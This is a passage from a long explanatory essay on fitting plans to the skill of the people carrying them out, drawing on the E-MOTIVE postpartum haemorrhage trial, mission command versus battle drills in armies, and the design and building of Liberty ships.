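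An advisor still can't drop the routine part, because the line on the drape triggers a response only if someone reads it. But the advisor could give the checks to someone with fewer competing duties, as some South African hospitals did when nursing assistants took over about a third of the first checks.

### What staff record and what they do

Even when staff follow a plan well, surveys can overstate how often they use it. In the survey, 93% of staff whose hospital had an emergency trolley or case said they always or often used it, but observers saw one at the bedside for 63% of haemorrhages.

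Which patients a hospital counts matters at least as much as whether it reports honestly. The usual-care hospitals gave the bundle to about 36% of the women they diagnosed with haemorrhage, but to only 19% of all the women who had one. Their own records would have produced the higher figure, because those records omit haemorrhages that nobody noticed. The trial could count the missed cases only because its staff weighed every drape. Staff also photographed each drape on the scale with the reading visible, as the trial's monitors had recommended after doubts arose about a pilot hospital's data. Ontario had no such check on whether staff had held the conversation that a completed form recorded.

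Pressure to comply can widen the gap between what staff record and what they do. Nearly half of the staff in the E-MOTIVE survey worried about disciplinary measures if they didn't use the bundle. In this trial, that worry probably encouraged real use, because outsiders were measuring blood loss. Where the only evidence is a form that staff fill in themselves, the same worry gives them a reason to complete it whether or not they did the steps.

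Focusing on one set of steps may also lead staff to neglect others. After a birth, staff should check that the placenta has come out whole, since a piece left behind can cause bleeding. Mammoliti and colleagues found that staff did this for 60% of women with a haemorrhage at E-MOTIVE hospitals and 94% at usual-care hospitals. The shortfall was concentrated in Nigeria, where the figure was 23%, so it may reflect local habits that predate the trial. But the bundle's compliance score left this check out, and an advisor that rewards staff for certain steps should also monitor important steps it does not reward.

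### Beyond the trial hospitals

WHO acted quickly on the results, recommending in 2023 that staff measure blood loss after every birth and treat haemorrhage with the bundle, supported by an implementation strategy. It has since added the trigger to its guidelines. *Introducing the E‐MOTIVE Bundle for the Management of Postpartum Hemorrhage* explains that staff should diagnose a haemorrhage at 300 mL of blood loss if the woman also has abnormal vital signs, or at 500 mL.

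Begum and colleagues describe a drape that staff in Dhaka make from polythene shopping bags for about five US cents. Keeping everything else in supply is harder. Staff told Bohren and colleagues that tranexamic acid was the drug most likely to run out, and some had asked mothers to buy supplies for their own care. Some staff worked shifts alone, although giving five treatments in 15 minutes takes a team. Temporary staff brought in to fill the gaps had not always learned the bundle.

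There is still little evidence on how well E-MOTIVE works outside a trial. Musie, Mdanda and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up implementation of the E-MOTIVE bundle for early detection and management*, found 14 articles on this and similar bundles. The articles mostly cover barriers, staff opinions and expert advice, and the evidence that E-MOTIVE reduces severe bleeding still comes from the original trial. The trial's former control hospitals should provide a better test, because they are now adopting the programme with less support from the research team.

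In one project in the review, 58 US hospitals worked for 18 months on a similar set of practices for haemorrhage. Nurses' participation in drills rose from zero to 92%, but measurement of blood loss rose only from 5% to 45%, so the hospitals still usually judged blood loss by eye.

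## Military orders: stating the aim or drilling the steps

Armies have to plan for people who are tired, frightened and often only partly trained, while an enemy tries to make the plan fail. They do this in two nearly opposite ways. In *mission command*, commanders state the aim and let subordinates choose the method. In the other approach, soldiers rehearse a few *battle drills*, standard sequences of actions they can carry out on a short command, and a higher headquarters decides which drill to use, where and when.

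Both methods respond to a problem that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called *friction* in the early 19th century. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote in *On War*. His example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, which is easy with good horses on a main road. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road is bad and night falls, and the traveller is glad to arrive at all. In war, rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general.

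A battalion is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay the rest. Danger and exhaustion make this worse. Clausewitz compares action in war to walking in water, where people struggle with a movement that is easy on land. This friction lowers $p$, the chance of getting each step right, and bad weather or fear can lower it for everyone at once. Error rates from peacetime exercises are therefore a poor guide to error rates in war. A general needs to understand friction well enough not to expect more precision than it allows.

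### Orders that state the aim

Mission command grew out of Prussia's defeat by Napoleon at Jena. Reformers came to believe that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan is reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, and warned that a general who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than one person can do. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) recounts this history and sets out the modern version of the method.

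An order written this way contains:

- the mission and the units taking part
- the *commander's intent*, which gives the purpose, the key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end
- the general scheme of the operation
- a task for each unit, with the reason for it
- the minimum of coordination between units.

It leaves out how to do the tasks, along with anything that standing procedures already cover. The intent should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

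The manual's model is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant asked Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as possible, and left the method to him. But Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan. Sherman sent it within a week and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant had only described a common effort, so this promise showed that Sherman understood the campaign's purpose. An advisor could check a plan just as easily by asking the people who will carry it out to explain how they intend to do it.

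Subordinates have a duty to adapt when the situation changes. They follow their orders until the orders no longer fit, then consider whether a different action would serve the commander's intent and be worth the risk of disrupting other units. If there is time, they contact the commander first. Otherwise they act and report when they can.

In March 1945 the US VII Corps was supposed to meet another American army near Paderborn to surround the German forces in the Ruhr. Strong resistance stopped its leading troops 10 kilometres short of the town. The corps commander, J. Lawton Collins, suggested to the other army's commander that they meet at the village of Lippstadt instead. The two forces met there on 1 April and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. Collins could change the meeting place because everyone involved knew that the purpose was to surround the Germans, and meeting at Lippstadt would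 do that as well as meeting at Paderborn.

Knowing the purpose also helps when a plan has collapsed. In July 1943, 3,400 American paratroopers jumped over Sicily to protect an amphibious landing, but high winds scattered them across the island, far from their drop zones. Without waiting to regroup, small bands cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. Some German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the true figure.

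These stories show that adding a purpose to a list of tasks can give people a way to judge alternatives the planner never considered. But the army chose the stories to illustrate its own doctrine, so they don't show how often initiative fails.

### What delegation requires

The staff of VII Corps had served with Collins almost without interruption since before the Normandy landings, and the corps needed only about two formal orders a month. Few organizations start with that much shared experience. The U.S. Army manual lists competence and mutual trust among the requirements of mission command, and says there are few shortcuts to trust. Officers also need a common doctrine, so that a short phrase means the same thing to all of them.

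Subordinates have to learn judgment by using it, which means making mistakes. The manual recommends that commanders sometimes let a subordinate carry out an overly risky decision in training, as long as it endangers no lives. Commanders should stand behind subordinates who make honest mistakes, but not those who repeat them or act outside the commander's intent. Subordinates who expect punishment for a reasonable decision that turns out badly will wait for instructions, even when doctrine allows them to act on their own.

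An army can adopt the vocabulary of mission command without practicing it. *Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011) examines how the American, British and Israeli armies took up mission command after rediscovering it in the 1980s, and finds mixed success. In its account, an army changes the idea when writing it into doctrine, because it interprets the idea through its own culture, and what officers actually do then differs from the doctrine. The German original depended on trust that subordinates would act wisely without supervision, which an army can't gain by translating a manual.

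American generals have acknowledged problems with mission command. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, General Stephen Townsend says many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and other senior leaders say mandatory training had deprived junior leaders of chances to lead. A 2019 article by Townsend and two colleagues, quoted in War Room, blamed bureaucracy at home bases. An officer who needs permission for routine matters in peacetime is unlikely to improvise confidently in battle.

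Even the German army, which invented the method of stating the aim, had trouble with it. In May 1940, its armoured columns had to follow detailed timetables along narrow roads through the Ardennes forest. Some commanders disliked their assigned routes and did not keep to the timetables, and the resulting disorder risked spreading along the columns. On the second day their superior, Ewald von Kleist, blamed the problems mainly on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with death. Within days the same force reached the river Meuse, where crossing quickly depended on those leaders taking the initiative.

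Initiative was harmful on the roads because each column's movement affected the others, but useful at the river because local commanders could see openings that their superiors couldn't. An advisor to a civilian organization could apply the same distinction by fixing the steps where many people depend on one another's timing, and leaving the method open where the people doing the work can see facts that the planner can't.

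### A menu of drills

The Soviet army drilled the steps instead, and its Russian successor kept much of this approach. *The Russian Way of War* (Grau and Bartles, 2016) describes a Russian commander as picking from a "menu" of known tactics. A battalion practises moving in column, spreading out as it nears the enemy, and deploying to fight. Soviet training also set standard times for drills, so a headquarters could predict how long each would take. Tables estimate what share of an enemy unit a given amount of artillery will destroy in a given time.

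Planning is quick because every unit knows the drills. An order may need only a map with the commander's signature and a few notes in the margin. Battalion staffs are tiny by Western standards. Several simple drills can combine into a manoeuvre that looks complicated from outside, although each unit is only doing something it has practised many times.

The brigade adapts the plan, so a battalion whose attack fails doesn't have to find a cleverer method. A brigade usually attacks in two waves, or *echelons*, with half to two-thirds of its strength in the first. If the first wave breaks through in one place and fails in another, the brigade sends the second wave only to the place where it broke through, even if that means attacking in a different direction than planned.

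Drills suit conscripts because someone who serves for a year or two can learn a few drills well but has little time to learn to recognize when a plan has stopped making sense. Like the treatment bundle for bleeding after birth, a drill spares people decisions when they are least able to make them. Because every unit uses the same drills, a replacement can join a new unit without first learning its habits.

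The same uniformity helps an enemy who knows the drills. It also leaves everyone dependent on headquarters, which may be wrong. Grau and Bartles report that Russian defenders have no right to withdraw without orders, even if they are surrounded and have lost communications. The rule exists because a force that holds out behind the enemy's front restricts the enemy's choices and can wait for a counterattack. But if headquarters has misjudged the battle and no counterattack is coming, the rule wastes the force.

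In practice the two systems differ less than this suggests. *Russia How They Fight*, a US Army handbook, reports that Russian ground forces believe in decentralized control of the tactical battle within centralized control of the larger operation. Grau and Bartles say that Russian officers should treat the standard figures as averages and use them imaginatively. American doctrine also depends on drills, because commanders can concentrate on the problem only if they trust their units to carry out standard tasks without explanation.

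### One river crossing, ordered both ways

Suppose a brigade is attacking northward and fears that enemy reserves will use a road on the far side of a river to reach its flank. It sends a battalion to cross a bridge and block the road by noon.

A mission order would read roughly, "Block the eastern road by noon so that enemy reserves can't reach the main attack." It would also include that the bridge seems intact, that a platoon of engineers with boats is available, and that the battalion must stay south of a certain village because other units will be shelling the ground beyond it. The battalion commander decides who crosses first and how.

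When orders drill the steps, the battalion gets a map with an arrow over the bridge and marks on the approach road showing where the column should spread out and where it should deploy to fight. The artillery has a timetable for shelling the far bank. The first objective is the enemy trench beyond the bridge, and the next is the road.

At eight o'clock the enemy destroys the bridge. The commander with the mission order can use the boats or look for a ford. If the road is within range, the battalion may be able to block it with missiles and artillery from the near bank. A commander whose orders say only to cross is unlikely to think of that. But an inexperienced commander with a mission order might choose a ford that another battalion needs, launch the boats under fire, or lose the morning deciding.

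The drilled battalion halts, takes up a rehearsed defensive position and reports. If the brigade has sent other battalions to other bridges, it can send its reserves across wherever one has succeeded. If the report never arrives, the brigade may keep planning as if the first battalion were across.

Some invented figures show when each method is better. They give the chance that a battalion achieves its aim:

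| | Bridge intact, steps prescribed | Bridge intact, method left open | Bridge gone, method left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced battalion | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Experienced battalion | 95% | 90% | 70% |

Assume for now that a battalion with prescribed steps always fails if the bridge is gone. If the chance of losing the bridge is $d$, prescribing is better for the inexperienced battalion when

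$$0.9(1-d) > 0.6(1-d) + 0.2d,$$

which is true whenever $d$ is below 60%. For the experienced battalion, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7%. The inexperienced battalion should therefore get a drill unless the plan will more likely than not fall apart, while the experienced one should get an aim unless almost nothing can go wrong.

A headquarters can also make up for inexperience by sending more battalions. Suppose each bridge has an even chance of surviving. An inexperienced battalion with a drill then succeeds 45% of the time. If the brigade sends three such battalions to three bridges, at least one gets across about 83% of the time, slightly better than the 80% for a single experienced battalion that is free to choose its own method. This takes three times the troops, and the 83% figure assumes that each bridge's survival is independent of the others'. If the enemy destroys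 either all of the bridges or none, the chance drops to 50%.

Real armies mix the two approaches. The U.S. Army manual lists river crossings among the operations that may need more central control, because many units have to use the same few crossing points in a short time. An American brigade would probably set the times and order of crossing but let its battalions decide how to fight on the other side.

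### The evidence from Ukraine

Early accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion seemed to strongly favour stating the aim over drilling the steps. The former Ukrainian defence minister Andriy Zagorodnyuk told Fortune (2022) that Ukraine's survival owed much to reforms that moved decisions to the lowest possible level. Small Wars Journal's *What National Culture Teaches Us About Mission Command* describes Russian commanders who kept trying to follow orders they could no longer carry out. Their forces suffered heavy casualties while following instructions to bypass Ukrainian strongpoints. Many Russian generals died after moving close to the front to direct their troops.

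Neither account isolates the effect of command style. Zagorodnyuk had led the defence ministry during the reforms, and the journal article argues that Americans are culturally suited to mission command. Russia also badly misjudged the resistance it would meet, and that mistake could have defeated an army with either system. But rigid obedience made the mistake more damaging, because units kept following a plan that no longer fitted the facts.

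Later evidence suggests that Ukraine hadn't fully adopted mission command either. Nine Ukrainian commanders told the Kyiv Independent of false reports between ranks, people shifting the blame for failures, and a tendency to put holding positions ahead of saving lives. After nearly four years of full-scale war, the chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces regarded mission command as a culture that still needed time, education, a stronger corps of sergeants and a new type of officer, according to ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025).

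*Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* gives the most detailed comparison of methods. It draws on three years of visits to Ukrainian forces, up to January 2025, and describes those forces as experienced but poorly trained and mostly conscripted. Their small attacks have become hard to coordinate. For example, a unit may need to jam enemy drones while it moves, then stop jamming so that its own drones can strike.

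The article describes three ways to manage these changes. A headquarters can direct each one, but a large headquarters is easy to find and destroy. Units can use drills, but these are hard to coordinate when the units can't see one another. The third way, planning and rehearsing the whole operation, has worked best. It is also brittle, because units have to delay the operation if conditions change and can't exploit a success beyond the planned objective.

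That result supports prescribing the steps for people with little training, but these troops rehearse the particular operation shortly before carrying it out, instead of relying on a general drill they learned long ago. An advisor could have a civilian organization rehearse its plan in the same way if it has time to practise and can postpone the start.

The article harshly criticizes the Russian use of rigid drills because an enemy can predict and exploit them. Senior Russian officers have noticed this too. The NATO Defense College describes a book in which Valery Gerasimov, who became chief of the Russian general staff in 2012, and several colleagues urge officers to give up standard courses of action. In one example, a commander shelled the enemy for three days before attacking. The next time, the enemy expected shelling first, so the commander attacked without it and quickly took the settlement.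 Both plans were simple, and the surprise came from the choice between them, so an army can keep its drills easy without always using them in the same order.

### When headquarters can watch

Moltke delegated partly because a 19th-century general couldn't see what was happening. Drones have changed that. A Ukrainian battalion headquarters typically keeps six in the air, four of them watching the front line and the troops on both sides of it. A general far to the rear can see the same pictures and can often spot a mistake as it happens.

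*Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations* reports that Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, has often called battalion and even company commanders directly to give instructions. It finds that such interventions tend to slow units down, because the units start waiting for the next call. The officers in between lose track of what the general wants and struggle to regain control when the general's attention shifts.

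Some interventions do help. A company that has broken through may not know that it is about to leave the area where friendly jamming protects it from drones. A higher headquarters with a map of radio signals can see the boundary and warn the company before it suffers heavy losses. The headquarters supplies the missing fact and leaves the company to decide what to do. The article also recommends that a headquarters use the weapons under its own command to make up for a unit's mistakes, instead of trying to correct every movement.

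Live pictures leave out a great deal. In the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott points out that a symbol on a screen shows where a company is but not whether its leader has slept in the past 48 hours or whether the soldiers trust their new replacements. He also recounts how, in 1915, the Russian officer Aleksandr Svechin received an order to hold a forward position hours after his regiment had begun to withdraw. Headquarters reprimanded Svechin for disobeying. When Svechin met the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of the withdrawal and that headquarters had issued the reprimand largely to protect itself on paper.

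### What a more capable planner would change

The U.S. Army manual gives two reasons why one person can't run a battle. Nobody is well enough informed to make every important decision, and nobody can keep up with the number of decisions. A very capable planner would remove the second reason. In Ukraine, attempts to coordinate all jamming from above have overwhelmed headquarters, and companies have done better by coordinating directly with their neighbours. A machine that could handle thousands of jamming requests at once might do better still. But it would still depend on information from people and sensors, so the first reason would remain.

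Suppose that after the bridge falls, the planner can send the battalion a new drill, such as one for crossing the river by boat. This helps only if an accurate report reaches the planner in time, the planner chooses well, and the new order gets back in time. If an accurate report arrives in time 70% of the time and the order does 80% of the time, the battalion gets useful instructions in 56% of cases with a planner that always chooses well, and in about 45% with one that chooses well four times in five.

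The inexperienced battalion should wait for new instructions rather than improvise if they arrive in more than about 22% of cases, which they do with either planner. For the experienced battalion the threshold is about 74%, which neither planner reaches, so it should improvise. Making the planner perfect changes neither choice, but better communications would change the experienced battalion's. If reports and orders each succeeded 95% of the time, the perfect planner's instructions would arrive in about 90% of cases, and the experienced battalion should wait for them too.

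Fast reports strengthen the case for prescribing steps, especially to people with little training, but only if the reports are true. Commanders who falsify reports to avoid blame would mislead a brilliant planner as easily as an ordinary one. An advisor therefore has a practical reason to protect people who report bad news, even if it never lets them choose their own methods. France's army relied on central control in 1940, and its doctrine assumed excellent communications, a good view of the situation and an enemy as deliberate as the French. Technology might provide the first two, but the enemy will still try to disrupt communications.

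Staff also come to depend more on the planner as they use it. If experienced staff wait for instructions that are nearly always good, they get less practice at deciding for themselves, and their 70% chance of finding another way across the river will presumably fall. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes that AI instead condense the large volume of battlefield information while frontline commanders keep their autonomy. That seems better for experienced staff, as long as they have the authority to act on what they learn.

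Inexperienced staff need the drills first, because they can't choose sensibly among methods they have never practised. But they should also know the purpose. In the example, the inexperienced battalion gets no useful instructions from the perfect planner 44% of the time. If it then improvises with a 20% chance of success instead of standing still, its overall chance after losing the bridge rises from about 50% to 59%. To achieve this, the order needs only one sentence stating the purpose and a clear rule about how long to wait before acting on it. Without the rule, people who know the purpose may abandon a good plan too early, as the German commanders did in the Ardennes.

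## Ships and products designed for inexperienced builders

In 1941 American shipyards had a few weeks at most to train people who had never built a ship, so the government gave them a ship that was easier to build, the 441-foot Liberty cargo ship. Designing a product so that it is easy to make with the workers and tools available is called *design for manufacturability*. Eighteen yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, nobody has built so many of any other kind of ship.

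### An old engine and a borrowed hull

In 1940 German submarines were sinking British cargo ships faster than British yards could replace them. A British mission went to North America to order 60 plain cargo ships, and the US Maritime Commission soon adopted a modified version of the design for its own emergency fleet. In *Workhorse of the Fleet*, Bourneuf (1990) reconstructs that decision from the commission's records.

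The ship had a triple-expansion steam engine, in which the same steam drives pistons in three cylinders, one after another. Modern ships had turbines, but a turbine needs precisely cut gears, and the machinery for cutting them was scarce. The old engine also suited the crews, because planners expected to man the ships with young beginners and elderly sailors recalled from retirement, and many marine engineers already knew this kind of engine.

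The main sacrifice was speed. A Liberty ship made about 11 knots, while the later Victory ship carried almost the same load at 17 knots, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945). On a round trip with 6,000 nautical miles of sailing and 20 days in port, the Liberty would need about 43 days and the Victory about 35. The Liberty would therefore deliver only 19% less cargo per year despite being 35% slower. At those rates, a Liberty that entered service a year before a Victory would stay ahead in total cargo for a little over five years. This calculation ignores the greater danger that submarines posed to slow ships. Congress understood that it was paying for a "five-year" vessel that couldn't compete in normal trade.

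In January 1941 the commission's designers spent a few days drawing a hull that would have been even easier to build, made almost entirely of straight lines. Plates that curve in two directions need special fitting and pressing, and a model showed that the new hull would need fewer such plates than the British one. But nobody had tested how the new shape would behave at sea. The commission also trusted only one firm, Gibbs & Cox, to produce working drawings quickly enough, and that firm was already converting the British plans, which arranged the views of an object differently and would have confused American workers. The commission's vice chairman judged that bending the extra frames would add only slightly to the labour, and chose the proven British hull.

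### A yard arranged for beginners

The industrialist Henry Kaiser had built roads and dams but never a ship. Clay Bedford, who managed Kaiser's yards at Richmond, California, told Invention & Technology that perhaps 18 to 20 of the 96,000 workers there were experienced shipfitters. Bedford's managers responded by changing the conditions in which people worked.

Welders use an electric arc to melt the edges of two steel plates together. This is fairly easy on a flat surface below the welder, difficult on a vertical one and harder still overhead. Many joints inside a half-built hull are vertical or overhead, so the Richmond shipyards built large sections of the ship on frames on the ground and turned them over with cranes to let welders keep working downwards. This made welders more likely to produce good welds without extra training.

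The frames also served as *jigs*, which hold parts in the right position so that nobody has to measure. Workers assembled the engine-room pipes around a full-size wooden dummy of the engine, away from the cramped ship. The deckhouse, where the crew lived, moved down an assembly line in four pieces, the largest weighing 72 tons.

Since each person did only a few operations, training could be short. At South Portland, Maine, new workers chose from over 60 positions and took 30-day courses instead of apprenticeships, according to the Historical Marker Project's *the work force*. *Shipyard Diary of a Woman Welder* (1944) describes a welder's amazement that eight days of training could make beginners useful. But the training didn't teach some of the judgment the job required. She still struggled to set the welding machine and to recognize when it was too hot or too cold, and a colleague with three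 months' experience wished the school had let them practise the welds they would do on the job.

The commission kept the design almost completely fixed. Parts were interchangeable, so it could buy them from 500 plants in 32 states and send them to whichever yard needed them most. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* reports that making changes during construction would have delayed the line, so yards often finished a ship and sent it straight to a repair yard, where other workers ripped out and changed things like doors.

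Workers could still improve the method. From August 1942 the commission paid prizes for ideas that saved time or materials, but it excluded suggestions for changing the ship itself. One winner proposed a two-edged die that cut and bevelled pipe in one operation, which saved 432 hours of labour per ship. By the end of 1944, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, over 3,000 suggestions had saved 31 million hours, enough to build about 50 Liberty ships at the average rate. The prizes cost about $143,000.

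### What made building faster

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also recorded how building times changed as yards completed more ships:

| Ships, in order of delivery | Days from keel to delivery | Hours of labour per ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 205 | 1,067,000 |
| 41st to 50th | 59 | 663,000 |
| 91st to 100th | 51 | 540,000 |
| 191st to 200th | 32 | 396,000 |
| 291st to 300th | 36 | 384,000 |

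The first three rows are averages for the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 ships by October 1944, and the last two are for the four largest. The first ship at each of the nine yards took an average of 237 days. Time reported that West Coast yards in the First World War averaged 309 days for somewhat smaller ships.

Hours of labour measure efficiency better than building time in days. The count of days starts when workers lay the keel, and prefabrication lets them do more of the work before that, so building time fell faster than hours of labour. In November 1942 Richmond launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and 15 hours after laying its keel, but workers had finished more than half of the welding and riveting beforehand.

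Ship 300 had essentially the same design as ship 1, so the simplicity of the design can't directly explain why it took so much less labour. The usual explanation is experience. Economists often describe it with a *learning curve*,

$$L_n = L_1\,n^{-b},$$

where $L_n$ is the labour that the $n$th ship takes and $b$ measures how fast the yard learns. At the four largest yards, labour fell from about 1,043,000 hours for the first ten ships to 384,000 for the thirtieth ten. On this curve, it fell by about 16% each time the number of completed ships doubled.

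But this calculation counts the effects of every other improvement during those years, including new equipment, as effects of experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, used National Archives records on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. Estimates of the learning rate depended on whether they included the new investment data, and part of the measured productivity gain came from lower quality.

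If new cranes and workshops alone had cut the labour per ship by a quarter, a figure invented for illustration, experience would have to account for a fall only to 512,000 hours, or about 12% per doubling. The equipment clearly made a difference. The yards that used the least labour had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with a more usual 20, and room to build large sections close to the slipways.

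Yards also differed widely in efficiency from the start. The first ten ships took an average of 740,000 hours each at the most efficient yard and 2,347,000 at the least efficient. Some of this gap may reflect earlier experience, since a few yards had already built the British version. Even so, a simple design evidently doesn't make up for a badly equipped or organized yard.

What builders learned from the simple Liberty ship helped them build the harder Victory ship. At the two yards that built the simplest type of Victory, the first five took 772,000 hours each, well below the 1,067,000 for the earliest Liberties in the table. The Victory was still more demanding, since by then the largest yards needed fewer than 400,000 hours for a Liberty. An organization that begins with an easy plan may therefore be able to execute a better one later, and its advisor should revisit the compromise as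 the staff improve.

The yards also seem to have kept what they learned. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget*, found that they lost much less knowledge over time than earlier researchers had estimated, and possibly none. Yet over 80,000 people worked at South Portland during the war, some only briefly. Perhaps much of the knowledge was in the jigs, drawings and order of work, which remained when workers left.

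### Why the ships cracked

In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker from one of Kaiser's yards, broke in two in still conditions. Soon afterwards its sister ship broke apart at the entrance to New York harbour. Observers described the seas there as very moderate, according to TWI, a British welding research organization. The US Navy set up a board to investigate. Of the 2,993 ships it examined, mostly Liberties, 432 had fractures. Most were minor, but 95 ships had cracks that reached the main structure of the hull, and five ships broke in two.

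Liberty ships fractured only when several causes coincided. Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* mainly blames the steel, which became brittle at temperatures common in the North Atlantic. The shape of the deck made this worse. A hull bends as it rides over waves, and the stress in the deck has to go around every opening. It concentrates more at sharp corners than around curves, and the Liberty ship had square hatches. About half of the serious fractures started at hatch corners, and another quarter started at a notch in the side for a ladder.

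Welding then let the cracks spread. A riveted hull is made of separate plates, so a crack that reaches the edge of one plate has to start again in the next. A welded hull is effectively one piece of steel, so a crack can run straight through a seam. Shipbuilders had used square corners on riveted ships without much trouble because the rivets usually limited the damage. Replacing rivets with welds made ships much easier to build, but it also removed a tolerance for error that the yards hadn't known was there.

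The board's final report in 1947 concluded that the specifications for the steel had been too loose and that stress locked into the steel was not a significant cause of the fractures, according to Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality*. Many people blamed the inexperienced welders, and Bourneuf lists poor welding and a bad sequence of welds among the causes because they could leave such stress. The board counted 25 complete fractures among 4,694 wartime merchant ships, or about one in 190. The Allies lost far more ships to the enemy, so the emergency design was probably still worthwhile.

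Yards kept most of the welding but rounded the hatch corners, braced weak points and added a few riveted seams to stop cracks from spreading. Riveting is slow, but these few seams restored much of the lost tolerance. After these changes, the number of ships that suffered fractures each month fell by more than 80%.

Other faults came from expecting too much of the people involved. The original design had no sealing ring where the propeller met its shaft, because someone assumed the parts would fit well. In mass production they didn't, and after several shafts failed the designers added a ring. The design also let crews decide how much oil to use in the engine. Some used too much, and the oil got into the boilers and ruined their tubes.

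### Asking whether each part must be separate

Manufacturers have since developed general methods for making products easier to build. The best-known method for counting parts comes from Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst. Dewhurst and Meeker write in *DFMA* that it grew out of work on automation in the 1970s, when factories found that their robots needed special equipment to feed and hold parts. A product that suits such a robot is usually easier for a person to assemble too.

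For each part, the designer asks whether it has to move relative to the others, be made of a different material, or be separate so that somebody can assemble or repair the product. If none of these applies, the designer should probably merge the part with its neighbour. PALNI's *Design for Manufacture and Assembly Best Practices*, a university textbook, always counts screws and other fasteners as non-essential, though it notes that a design rarely reaches the theoretical minimum number of parts. Part-count efficiency is the number of essential parts divided by the total, and it should exceed 80% according to the University of Arkansas' *Design for Assembly Principles*.

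A plastic box for a circuit board might consist of a base, the board, a lid, four screws and four washers. The base is essential, the board is a different material, and the lid has to be separate so that workers can insert the board. Three of the 11 parts are therefore essential, an efficiency of 27%. If the lid snaps into place, the box needs no screws or washers and the efficiency is 100%. If workers make a mistake with one part in 200, 5.4% of the 11-part boxes contain a mistake, compared with 1.5% of the three-part boxes.

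The new box has the same weakness as a welded ship, though. A lid held by four screws will probably stay on if a worker forgets one, but a lid held by two plastic clips may fall off if one breaks. A designer who removes parts has to check whether they served any purpose beyond the intended one.

Making each part simple can also make the product harder to build. Under a common guideline, designers avoid complicated bent sheet-metal parts and join two simple ones instead. Boothroyd Dewhurst, which sells software for the method, estimated that in a run of 100,000 the single complicated part would cost 67.8 cents and the two simple ones $1.05, including 20 cents to join them. In another of the company's examples, a locomotive component cost $84 and took workers 23 minutes to assemble, while a single casting would cost $25 and need no assembly.

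These savings didn't require a worse product. *Countering Old-School Views on Design*, in Assembly Magazine, describes a manufacturer that first tried to make a vehicle's lamp cheaper by removing its guard and rubber mounts. Engineers who looked at the assembly work found that they could build the guard and bracket into a casting already on the vehicle, which cut the cost by 45.5% and kept all the lamp's functions. By combining steps instead of deleting them, a good designer can sometimes avoid the loss that the arithmetic of long and short plans attached to every simplification.

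Designing a product for easy assembly is much cheaper before production starts. *Design for Assembly* considers a product that costs $2.22, of which 98 cents is manual assembly. Even with so much to save, it says that redesigning a product already in production just to reduce assembly costs would almost certainly not be worthwhile, because the manufacturer would have to buy new tooling.

### Making mistakes impossible or obvious

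Even after every sensible simplification, people will sometimes get the remaining steps wrong. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, developed *mistake-proofing* for these steps. He held that mistakes are inevitable but that the resulting defects can be prevented. According to Hamilton, who runs a manufacturing consultancy, managers had called the method "fool-proofing" until Shingo objected that this insulted the workers.

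In one of Shingo's early examples, workers assembling a two-button switch sometimes forgot to put a spring under each button. In the new method, they counted two springs into a small dish before assembling each switch. If a spring was left in the dish at the end, the worker knew at once that the switch was missing one.

Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, contrast this with a device at General Motors. A machine there welded nuts to the underside of a metal panel, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feeder jammed, the machine welded nothing, and sometimes nobody noticed until the car was partly built and there was no nut for a bolt. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the part of the machine that held the nut. Current flowed only when a nut was in place, and the machine would not complete its cycle without current.

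The wire stops the process automatically, but the dish works only if someone looks at it, as with the marked drape for measuring blood loss. Baudin (2014) objects that the dish isn't really mistake-proof and that it adds the work of counting. The dish may still be worthwhile, because even an imperfect check can catch most of the forgotten springs. Grout and Downs give no measured results for either device.

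Grout and Downs also find that mistake-proofing works well for omissions but less well than statistical sampling for measurements that vary, such as the width of a hole. A mistake-proofing device has to detect a condition that somebody already knows is important. A gauge could have stopped a shipyard from using a plate of the wrong thickness, but not from using brittle steel, which met the specification.

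### Where the difficulty went

Before a beginner can weld two flat plates on a jig, other people have to design the jig and work out the shape of the plates and the order of assembly. People who could do this work were hard to find. The wartime booklet *Ships for Freedom* reports that at one point early in 1941, public employment offices could fill less than 2% of openings for loftsmen, the skilled workers who draw a ship's curves at full size. The offices were also short of marine architects and template makers. An early Maritime Commission planning memo listed "managerial brains" first among the programme's likely bottlenecks.

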